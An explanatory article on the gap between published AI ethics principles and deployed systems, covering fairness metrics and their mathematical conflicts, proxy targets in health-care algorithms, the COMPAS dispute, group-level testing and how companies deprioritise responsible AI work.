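# Gaps between AI ethics principles and deployed AI systems, and how they produce unequal outcomes

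## What AI ethics principles promise and what counts as a gap

An AI ethics principle is a published general commitment about how an organisation will build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Most are short: systems should treat people fairly, somebody should answer for their mistakes, and the people they affect should be able to find out how they work. Governments, companies, universities and charities have published many such principles since about 2016. Many of the same organisations also run AI systems that rank job applicants, price loans, select patients for treatment or check benefit claims, and these systems do not always meet the commitments. Researchers call this shortfall a gap between principles and practice, or an implementation gap. When the broken commitment concerns fairness, the system harms some groups of people and not others.

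### The published principles

Nobody has a full count of AI ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 sets, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, professional societies and non-profits, with one each from a federation of trade unions and a political party. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, collected 200 documents from 37 countries, nearly a third of them from 2018. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, repeat an earlier figure of over 160. The totals differ partly because reviewers search in different places and disagree about what separates a set of principles from an ordinary policy paper. Corrêa and colleagues read five languages and found only one document from Africa, so even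 their larger collection surely misses many.

What the documents have in common is easier to establish. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, took six high-profile statements, listed the 47 principles in them and sorted all 47 under five headings. Four of the headings come from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: AI should do good, for human well-being and in some of the statements for the planet too.
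- Non-maleficence: AI should not do harm. Privacy, security and the avoidance of misuse belong here.
- Autonomy: people should keep the power to decide which decisions they hand to a machine, and be able to take them back.
- Justice: AI should spread its benefits and avoid unfair discrimination.

Floridi and Cowls added explicability, which covers two questions at once: how a system works, and who is responsible for the way it works.

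Jobin and colleagues counted how many of 84 documents mentioned each principle and arrived at a slightly different list. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (41) and autonomy (34) appeared in fewer than half, and no principle appeared in all of them. Most of the difference between the lists comes from grouping, since Floridi and Cowls combine transparency and responsibility as explicability and place privacy under non-maleficence.

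AI ethics principles converge in vocabulary, but Floridi and Cowls warn that the issuers often use similar terms to mean different things. On justice, the Montreal Declaration refers to eliminating discrimination, the Asilomar principles to shared prosperity, and a European Commission advisory group to equal access and the defence of social insurance. A system could satisfy one of these and violate another. Positions on privacy vary as much. Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2018 Chinese white paper that accepts that AI may gather information beyond what people have consented to, and an Indian discussion paper that calls for making the public aware enough to consent properly.

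Of the 200 AI ethics documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, 98% are guidelines that carry no legal obligation, and only 2% include practical means of implementation, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for removing bias from a model. Whether an issuer follows its own principles therefore depends mostly on the issuer, unless another law covers the same conduct.

### One commitment, followed into a system

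Microsoft is a convenient example because it has published both a principle and rules meant to put it into effect. Its *Principles and approach* web page, still online in September 2026, includes the sentence "AI systems should treat all people fairly." What would have to be true of a running system for it to meet that principle?

Microsoft (2022) set detailed requirements in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for its product teams. One goal covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, health care, housing, insurance or social welfare. The team first identifies the demographic groups at risk, including groups defined by several characteristics. It then checks whether its data cover those groups and chooses its measures. For each measure, it records a target, which is the largest difference it will accept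 between the rates at which groups receive the resource. Then it tests the system, reconsiders the design with particular attention to differences above the target, records any factors that justify the remaining differences, and publishes those differences for customers. A companion goal covers quality of service, such as speech recognition that works worse for some speakers. For this goal, the team may also set a minimum level of performance for every group. After release, the team must keep testing the system and make a plan whenever it no longer meets a target.

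Suppose a hospital uses such a system to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing. On this reading, the hospital meets its commitment to fairness only if somebody has named the groups and set a limit on the difference between them, the hospital knows which patients belong to which group, and the measured difference is within that limit and still is a year later. A deployed system also includes the staff and procedures that act on the model's output. If the hospital offers places by telephone and in one language, the rate to measure is how often patients in each group actually get a place, rather than how often the model selects them.

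Microsoft's 2022 text sets no numerical target and leaves each team to choose its own. The allocation goal also does not prohibit releasing a system that misses its target; it requires the team to reconsider, justify and publish. A team could therefore comply fully and still release a system whose results many readers of the one-sentence principle would call unfair. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the Standard that year around models, platform services and applications, with core requirements that always apply and others for particular scenarios. The 2022 version is one detailed interpretation of the principle and should not be taken for the current rules.

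### Where a commitment can fail

The implementation gap is the difference between what a published principle commits an organisation to and what its deployed system and procedures do. The definition includes procedures because some promises have little to do with the model. A lender that promises accountability but gives rejected applicants no way to complain has a gap, even if its model predicts accurately.

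A commitment can fail before anyone writes code if nobody turns it into a requirement. Microsoft has said it was in roughly this position, with six principles and product teams that needed concrete guidance on what they meant. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that most principles are too abstract to guide design. To gauge the gap, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) compared 100 sets of principles from 29 countries with 121 published means of carrying them out, from only 14 countries. The 121 included 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines and 20 laws or regulations, but just 10 training courses. Tidjon and Khomh blamed the gap on a lack of effective tools and practical training. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) listed five explanations, including that there are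 too many tools. The two papers could both be right if there are many tools but few of them work. A count of tools is weak evidence either way because it doesn't show whether anyone has used them on a live system.

In other cases the requirement exists but the team doesn't meet it. A team required to test its system separately for each group might release it without testing, or find a difference larger than the target allows and change nothing. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish this from a missing requirement, because the unequal result is the same and the document that states the requirement is usually internal.

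A system can also meet its requirement at release and stop meeting it later. The hospital may start taking patients from a new district or raise the score a patient needs for a place, or the vendor may update the model. The allocation rates then change, but unless somebody measures them again, the old test result stays on file. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (March 2026) lists monitoring after deployment among the topics on which published frameworks rarely give operational detail.

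 Harm and repair costs that build up because of foreseeable problems left alone at release go by the name of ethical debt.

### Measuring a difference between two groups

This version of the hospital example uses invented numbers. The programme is for people with uncontrolled diabetes. The system flags patients it predicts have the condition, and every flagged patient gets a place. Each group has 1,000 patients.

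| | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | count | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the condition | count | 210 | 140 |
| Flagged, without the condition | count | 70 | 80 |
| Base rate | with the condition ÷ all patients | 30% | 20% |
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all patients | 28% | 22% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.79 |
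| True positive rate | flagged with the condition ÷ all with the condition | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | flagged without the condition ÷ all without the condition | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | flagged with the condition ÷ all flagged | 75% | 64% |

The system is equally good at finding sick patients in both groups and equally prone to flagging healthy ones. Yet Group B gets fewer places, and a flag on a Group B patient is more often wrong. Both differences follow from the base rates:

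selection rate = (true positive rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The allocation rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.28 for Group A and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22 for Group B. An auditor who compares error rates will report no disparity, but one who compares allocation rates, as Microsoft's 2022 goal requires, will report a difference of six percentage points. If the team had set its target at five points, the system would fail.

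The team might answer that Group A has more diabetes and record this as a justifying factor. That is reasonable if the base rates are right. But if Group B's patients see doctors less often and more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed, the 20% figure is too low and the true positive rate is also wrong. The justification then rests on the inequality that the test should have detected.

It also matters whether being flagged helps or harms a person. In the hospital, a false positive gives a place to someone who did not need it. COMPAS is software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, so a false positive is a person marked as dangerous who then commits no crime. For defendants, the favourable decision is not being flagged. Corrêa and colleagues cite the 2016 finding that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to receive a higher-risk label and then not reoffend.

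### Better than the principle, or better than the doctors?

The discussion so far compares a system with what its owner promised. People who defend a system often compare it instead with the human process it replaced, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose that before the hospital bought the system, its doctors chose patients by hand and picked 30% of Group A and 15% of Group B. The system has cut the difference from fifteen percentage points to six. The hospital has still broken its commitment, because its target was five, but it has made access to the programme more even. Conversely, if the doctors had picked 25% of Group A and 24% of Group B, a system with a difference of four points would meet the target but leave Group B further behind Group A than before.

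The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital considering whether to switch the system off needs to compare it with the doctors who would take over again. A patient who wants to know whether the hospital kept its promise needs to compare the system's results with that promise, and learning that the doctors did worse would not settle her question. Comparing the system with the doctors is also harder, because it requires records of their past decisions, by group and for similar patients. It should cover errors as well as selection rates, because doctors who distributed places less evenly might still have found more of the sick patients. None of the nine requirements in Microsoft's 2022 allocation goal calls for measuring the process that a system replaces.

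### Ethics washing and good faith

Ethics washing means using ethics for the sake of one's reputation without letting it constrain what one does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) draws a similar definition from earlier work. The suspicion is old in this field. Mittelstadt reported the charge that industry's principles were virtue signalling meant to delay regulation, and found it hard to dismiss because such declarations do give policymakers a reason not to legislate.

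Wilfley and colleagues looked for signs of it in OpenAI's public language. Of 424 articles on the company's website up to July 2025, only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a related word, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts are poor evidence of OpenAI's conduct, because a company can test for bias under the heading of safety, or write often about ethics and test nothing. Since the definition depends on whether commitments constrain a company, better evidence would be whether OpenAI kept its commitments when doing so was expensive, for example by delaying a release or turning down a customer.

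A gap alone does not show ethics washing, because sincere people also produce gaps. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for work against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors. Many were sincerely committed to ethics, but some of their concerns never affected the systems, because their professions and institutions shaped which concerns they recognised as ethical problems and which they felt able to act on. For example, features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. A team can treat the choice to use these features as a technical question about data, and so create a gap without anyone deciding to break a promise.

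Do-Ngoc and Carmel go further and doubt that "gap" is a good description. In their view, people work out what a principle requires while they build a system, rather than starting with a finished principle and implementing it. This objection is serious when a promise never became a requirement, because it is then unclear what the organisation failed to do. It is much weaker when a team has written down a maximum difference and the system exceeds it. The 14 interviews are enough to show that a gap can arise without cynicism. But some were arranged through personal contacts, and the field has an unusually strong shared purpose, so they don't show how common cynicism is among companies that sell hiring software or credit scores.

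## Turning a principle into something a system can be tested for

In the earlier hospital example, a promise to treat people fairly became a limit of five percentage points on the difference between two groups. Turning the promise into that limit requires several choices, and somebody makes each one, even if only by accepting a vendor's default.

### From a sentence to a number

The table shows one route the hospital could take, with an alternative that reasonable people might prefer at each step.

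| Step | The hospital's choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The system should treat patients fairly | The system should benefit all patients |
| Concept | Equally sick patients have an equal chance of a place | Every group gets places at the same rate |
| Measurable quantity | Diabetes in the patient's records | Blood test results, or the cost of past care |
| Metric | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in selection rates |
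| Threshold | Five percentage points | Two percentage points |
| Groups | Group A and Group B | Each group divided by sex, age or language |

The second step can determine the result before anyone runs a test. In the earlier figures, the system found 70% of the sick patients in both groups, so it passes a test of the hospital's concept with a difference of zero. But it gave places to 28% of one group and 22% of the other, so it fails a test of the alternative. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes fairness as an essentially contested idea, meaning people can understand it fully and still disagree about what it requires. Comparing rates between groups also leaves out parts of fairness, such as whether a rejected patient can appeal or whether the hospital owes anything for past neglect.

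*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) observes that machine-learning researchers and practitioners tend to go straight from a broad idea to a measuring instrument, with little or no definition of that idea in between. Two teams can then report opposite results for the same system without noticing that they tested different things.

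The next loss comes from measurement. Patient records don't contain the need for nursing, so the team has to use something they do contain. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a similar example from hiring, where using past salary to measure an employee's quality carries old pay gaps into new decisions. Even monthly income can be measured badly. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received in a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The error affected people whose paydays did not line up with the period.

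Jacobs and Wallach borrow checks from the social sciences that would catch many such errors. These checks test whether a measure gives the same answer when nothing has changed, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and whether it predicts facts that the model did not use. Agreement can mislead, though, because scores that predict arrests will agree with each other even if none of them is a good measure of crime.

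A metric reduces the measurements to one figure, and a threshold turns that figure into a pass or a fail. No theory of justice provides a specific threshold, such as five percentage points. The test also covers only the groups the team listed. Even a complete specification can be dropped during development. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, warn that a team may write a principle into the business case and then remove it during coding, before the system goes live.

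### Mittelstadt's and Munn's objections

Medicine has principles much like those of AI ethics, and they do influence what doctors do. Mittelstadt argues that they work because of four supports that AI development lacks:

- Common aims and duties: doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. A technology company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders.
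- Professional history: medicine rewrote its rules after its worst failures. Experiments in Nazi Germany led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee syphilis study helped bring about US research rules in the 1970s. AI developers come from many fields and may never learn what their design choices did to anyone.
- Proven methods: ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents turn medical principles into daily rules. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities.
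- Accountability: a negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose the licence to practise. A computing society can expel a member, who can then carry on working.

The contrast is less sharp where AI is used in a profession that already has these supports. A doctor who acts on a software flag still owes the patient a duty of care. But the company that chose what the software predicts does not owe the patient the same duty, and a job applicant or borrower may have no professional who owes them one.

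A good test would supply only the third of Mittelstadt's four supports, proven methods for translating principles into practice. The other three concern whether anyone has a reason to run the test and act on the result. Without dismissing principles as worthless, Mittelstadt recommends clear requirements, independent audits, case studies of systems in production and licences for people who develop high-risk AI.

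*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) argues that AI ethics principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. In Munn's view, they are meaningless because a word such as "sustainability" is vague enough for the oil and gas industry to apply to its own AI. He calls them isolated because the companies and degree courses that introduce them otherwise pay ethics little attention, and toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them. For example, the advisory council that Google announced in 2019 would have had no power to stop a project. Munn cites an experiment in which telling software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. He also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics mattered but nobody said that their development work took it into account.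 He argues that writing principles does harm because it draws limited money and expertise away from better work.

The experiment is good evidence that handing people a code changes little, but poor evidence about a code that an employer enforces. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Munn may be right about wasted resources, but he gives no figures for what principles cost or what else the money would have bought.

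Munn's narrower alternative also weakens his conclusion. He favours measurable goals, audits, datasheets that record where a dataset came from, and model cards, which are short documents reporting how a model performs for different groups. Anyone writing a model card must decide which groups to compare and which differences matter. A principle that has gone through the steps above is one way to make that judgement about fairness.

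Morley and colleagues tried to show that the translation could be done in general. They reviewed 425 sources and turned each of five common principles into requirements. The requirements for justice included avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, auditability, an open procedure for trade-offs and a means of redress. They then sorted the available tools by principle and by seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. The results support Mittelstadt on one point, because tools for explaining a model's output during testing were plentiful but tools for deployment were scarce, and the vast majority of all the tools came with little help for developers in using them. A follow-up paper, *Ethics as a service*, described using such tools to close the gap between principles and practice as "currently ineffective".

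Some practitioners wanted ethical design specifications. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 54 practitioners, of whom 13% had used such specifications and 28% said they would find them useful. The survey circulated through social media and mailing lists, so its respondents probably cared about ethics more than most practitioners. Microsoft's 2022 Standard, with its named groups and recorded targets, is the kind of specification most of them lacked. Such a specification can make a principle testable, which answers the charge that the principle is meaningless. Whether teams use the tests, and use them properly, depends on their employers.

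### When cost stood in for illness

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing that matters. The standard example is commercial software used in US health care to select patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was meant to find the patients who would benefit most, but it predicted cost instead. Jacobs and Wallach explain that this design assumed both that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most and that they would cost the most.

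In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They used the risk scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white to compare the health of patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

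The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But cost depends on access to care as well as illness, and about $1,800 a year less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, for example, that each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group and $1,600 in another, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. A patient in the first group needs five conditions to qualify, while a patient in the second needs seven, because six come to only $9,600. Predicting cost more accurately would make the programme apply this difference more exactly.

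Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the hospital's threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, so they estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra help by more than half. The increase came from the simulation, which used the patients' actual illnesses, although some later accounts, including *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, attribute it to replacing the proxy.

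Changing what the model predicts had a large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data and found that Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer on national data covering about 3.7 million patients, where a target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

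The new target is still a proxy. Chronic conditions can go undiagnosed in a group with less access to care, so the comparison may understate the original disparity. The new target also keeps the uncertain assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from these programmes.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses that the main analysis concerned one algorithm at one medical centre, so the finding may not apply more widely. There is evidence that other health models also perform unevenly, though not always by race or because of a reliance on cost. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies in which models of deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer patients. It also notes that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether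 deployed health models produce biased results. The manufacturer in the 2019 case could have found the problem with a simple check of whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

Suppose the hospital has found a good measure of illness. It still has to choose a metric, and some attractive metrics are incompatible.

Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision. In a group of N people with base rate p, the system makes TPR × pN correct flags and FPR × (1 − p)N wrong ones. Dividing the correct flags by the total cancels N:

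PPV = (TPR × p) ÷ [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), writing the true positive rate as one minus the false negative rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the second and third factors are equal, but the first is equal only if the base rates are. When the base rates differ, the false positive rates must therefore differ too, unless the system produces no false positives or finds nobody.

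With 1,000 people in each group, a precision of 0.75 and a true positive rate of 0.6, the numbers are:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 300 ÷ 400 = 75% | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

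A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to receive one. The team could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 75%, but by the formula, the true positive rate would then fall to 15%, and the system would miss 425 of the 500 people it should find. If the team instead accepted a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, precision in the second group would fall to 43%.

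This arithmetic explains the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that its false positive rates differed for Black and white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so the label could not be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates. To match the white false positive rate while keeping the label equally reliable, the software would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

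Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions. First, scores should match actual rates in each group, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. Second, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do not have the outcome should also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

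The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of judges, so replacing the software with people would not avoid its constraint. It does not prove that algorithms cannot be fair, and it does not fix the size of the disparity. If the hospital raised precision from 75% to 90% at the same true positive rate, the two false positive rates in the table would fall to 6.7% and 1.7%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to five.

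Someone still has to choose who should bear the errors. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a choice about values and should be debated as one, because stating it in mathematics hides it from the people it affects most. The answer can reasonably vary with the decision. In a criminal court, a false positive can take away a person's freedom. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, then at the rates in the table, people who would not have reoffended would be given an average of 2.4 extra months in one group and 0.6 in the other. In the nursing programme, the worse error is to leave a sick person without help, so the hospital has good reason to prioritise equal true positive rates. A legislature, a regulator or the hospital's board can make that decision in public and give its reasons. The conflict between metrics is therefore a weak reason to leave fairness undefined, though a company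 that chooses privately can still pick whichever metric its system passes.

The recorded base rates may be wrong, as with undiagnosed diabetes, because the Broward figures count only people whom the authorities recorded as reoffending. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the national statistics for 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the error carries over to every metric that uses them.

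### The groups that a test leaves out

Every metric described so far requires the tester to know which group each person belongs to. This information is often missing, since a lender or employer may never have asked for it and some people will not answer. Jacobs and Wallach regard people's own reports as the best source and warn against inferring race or gender from other data, which can cause harm even when the inferences are carefully checked.

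Inferring people's group membership can also hide a disparity. Suppose a system selects 30% of Group A and 22% of Group B, the groups are the same size, and a method that guesses membership from names is right 80% of the time for each group. If its mistakes are unrelated to selection, the people it labels A will have a selection rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 22% = 28.4%, and the people it labels B will have a rate of 23.6%. The measured gap is 4.8 percentage points instead of the true eight, so the system passes a test that allows a gap of up to five. If the mistakes are related to selection, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Refusing to guess would leave the disparity unmeasured, but a small sample of self-reported data would show how often the guesses are wrong.

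Coarse categories cause a similar loss even when the records are complete. Imagine 100 people in each of these four cells:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 20 | 25% |
| Group B | 20 | 30 | 25% |
| Rate for the sex | 25% | 25% | |

Testing by group alone or by sex alone finds no disparity. Only testing group and sex together would show that women in Group B get places at two-thirds the rate of women in Group A. For the same reason, a broad label such as "Asian" can hide differences between the communities it covers.

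Testing smaller groups is the obvious remedy, but it gives noisy results. With 20 people in each of two groups and a true selection rate of 50% in both, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 16 percentage points. With 2,000 in each, the typical difference is 1.6 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises audits that compare a single figure with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule for impact ratios in US employment law, because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. It proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify where there are too few data to support a conclusion. An auditor would then report the result for a very small group as "unknown", which should not count as a pass. The hospital could collect more data or review those cases individually.

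### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

Some organisations try to avoid the problem by removing race or sex from the data, but it can persist without them. The cost-predicting software in the Obermeyer study did not use race as an input, yet unequal access to care had already shaped the costs it learned to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the scoring rule uses a person's other characteristics but not their group, and the conflict between fairness criteria still arises.

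Other data can also reveal the group indirectly, as a postcode does in a segregated city. Ferrara adds that a model might favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the effects cancel and a comparison of selection rates shows no difference. He proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. That difference may be justified, because two groups with different rates of diabetes will have different blood test results, and a hospital has good medical reasons to use them. Another of Ferrara's methods therefore tests for differences in ranking that remain after accounting for relevant features, and it also requires data on each person's group.

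A hospital can withhold race from a model and keep it in a separate file for testing. If it deletes race from all its records, the model's decisions stay the same, but the hospital can no longer test whether they differ by race.

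## How organisations decide which commitments get built

A written fairness test has no effect until someone runs it and someone with authority acts on the result. In companies, these are often different people with different managers and targets. The work of putting principles into effect, such as fairness testing, documentation and review, is called responsible AI work. How much of it reaches a product depends on who has time to do it and who can delay a release.

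### What 161 studies of industry found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account, reviewing 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who develop AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In 106 of the studies, researchers interviewed practitioners, with an average of 27 people per study. Surveys featured in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

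The evidence consists mostly of what practitioners say about their own companies, and people who agree to an interview about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Most participants worked in the United States or the United Kingdom. The review gives the US share of papers as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern predictive models, so they provide less evidence about companies that build large language models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of this kind.

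In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it, but participants in later studies usually had. The best evidence of a real change is a study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, because most other comparisons over time involve different people. Companies also created specialist jobs. Developers in the early studies tended to discover bias by chance or after a public complaint, whereas several studies since 2023 describe regular testing procedures, some of which start when a team first defines the problem. Free toolkits that calculate fairness metrics, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, were largely unknown at first but came into regular use in some teams.

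Priorities changed much less. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often rank responsible AI work below other AI development. Companies assign engineers to the core model first, and the people checking it for bias must work within the product team's budget and timetable. Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which even the people assigned to this work lacked the necessary expertise or training. These are counts of papers, so they show that the complaints are common but not how many companies they apply to.

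A company that hires its first three fairness specialists in the same year that it hires 300 product engineers has made progress on fairness but still gives it a low priority.

### One fairness concern on its way to a launch

Two interview studies suggest what might happen if a company were developing the patient-selection system from the earlier example and an employee noticed that it rarely flagged patients in Group B. Neither study covers hospital software. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI, 16 of whom worked at the same large company as two of the researchers.

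That employee might well have no formal responsibility for fairness. Only eight of the 22 advocates had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight spoke up when an issue arose in their ordinary work. When one advocate presented an argument about what customers wanted, an executive kept treating it as an accusation that the technology was racist. Other advocates avoid the words "responsible AI" and ask colleagues to imagine what could go wrong in a year's time.

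The product team is responsible for the system. If the company has an ethics team, it may hear about a problem with the system only because someone on it knows someone on the product team. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team "had no actual responsibility for any product" and had to go looking for products to work on. The managers who agreed to work with them were often already interested in fairness. A system can therefore go untested because its managers don't care about fairness, even though their indifference is a reason to test it.

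Short deadlines and missing data are the next obstacles. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures recalled a product team saying before a major launch, "You have 3 months before we ship". Some teams without demographic records divided users by language, region or postcode instead. One product team didn't give ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers used, so the staff had to write programs to collect the system's outputs.

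At a social media company without demographic data, the ethics team measured how much individual users' experiences differed and tried to reduce the variation, expecting differences between groups to shrink too. They may shrink, but individual variation can also fall without changing them. Suppose two users in Group A have quality scores of 10 and 6, and two in Group B have scores of 6 and 2. The group averages are 8 and 4. If the company changes the scores to 8 and 8 in Group A and 4 and 4 in Group B, the variance among the four users falls from 8 to 4, but the group averages stay the same.

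An employee who has measured a system may want to delay its launch until it improves, but in most of the cases that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about, the product team made the final decision. Ethics staff had more influence at companies with formal release reviews, where named reviewers had to approve each stage and could require urgent changes before release. An advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues described a review committee whose minimum standard a team must meet "or you cannot ship". Lawyers can have even more power. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that a single lawyer who says a regulation requires something can override any number of unhappy executives. Neither study reports how often anyone stopped a launch.

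The concern usually stalls after the problem is measured and before it is fixed. Ethics staff could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but many knew little about what the product teams then decided. An interviewee whose team had added a fairness metric to the company's testing platform said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Measuring a disparity takes the product team little effort, while fixing it might mean removing a feature or missing a deadline. The two sides often compromise by spreading the fixes over later releases. In the hospital example, the software would go on sale with the Group B problem on a list of fixes for the next version.

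Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version a company will release. Some of their interviewees thought that product managers should have the last word, because someone must weigh fairness against cost and usefulness. That is reasonable if the manager is accountable for all three, but most of the product teams in the interviews had goals for features and release dates and none for fairness.

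### Why small groups wait longest

Ethics staff often argue that a fairer product is a better product, since this appeals to managers with targets for growth or quality. The argument is strongest when the affected group is large. A rough formula shows why:

gain in overall accuracy = group's share of users × improvement within the group

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time for Group A, which makes up 95% of users, and 70% of the time for Group B, which makes up the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 89%. The team has time for one project. Bringing Group B up to 90% would raise overall accuracy by one point. Improving Group A from 90% to 92% would raise it by 1.9 points. A team with a target for overall accuracy will choose the second project, and the difference between the groups will grow from 20 points to 22.

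Ahlawat and colleagues found this reasoning in practice. An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team resisted because such a small part of the platform would not affect its main goals. Several ethics teams made similar choices to prove their worth, concentrating on widely used products where they could claim to have helped the most people.

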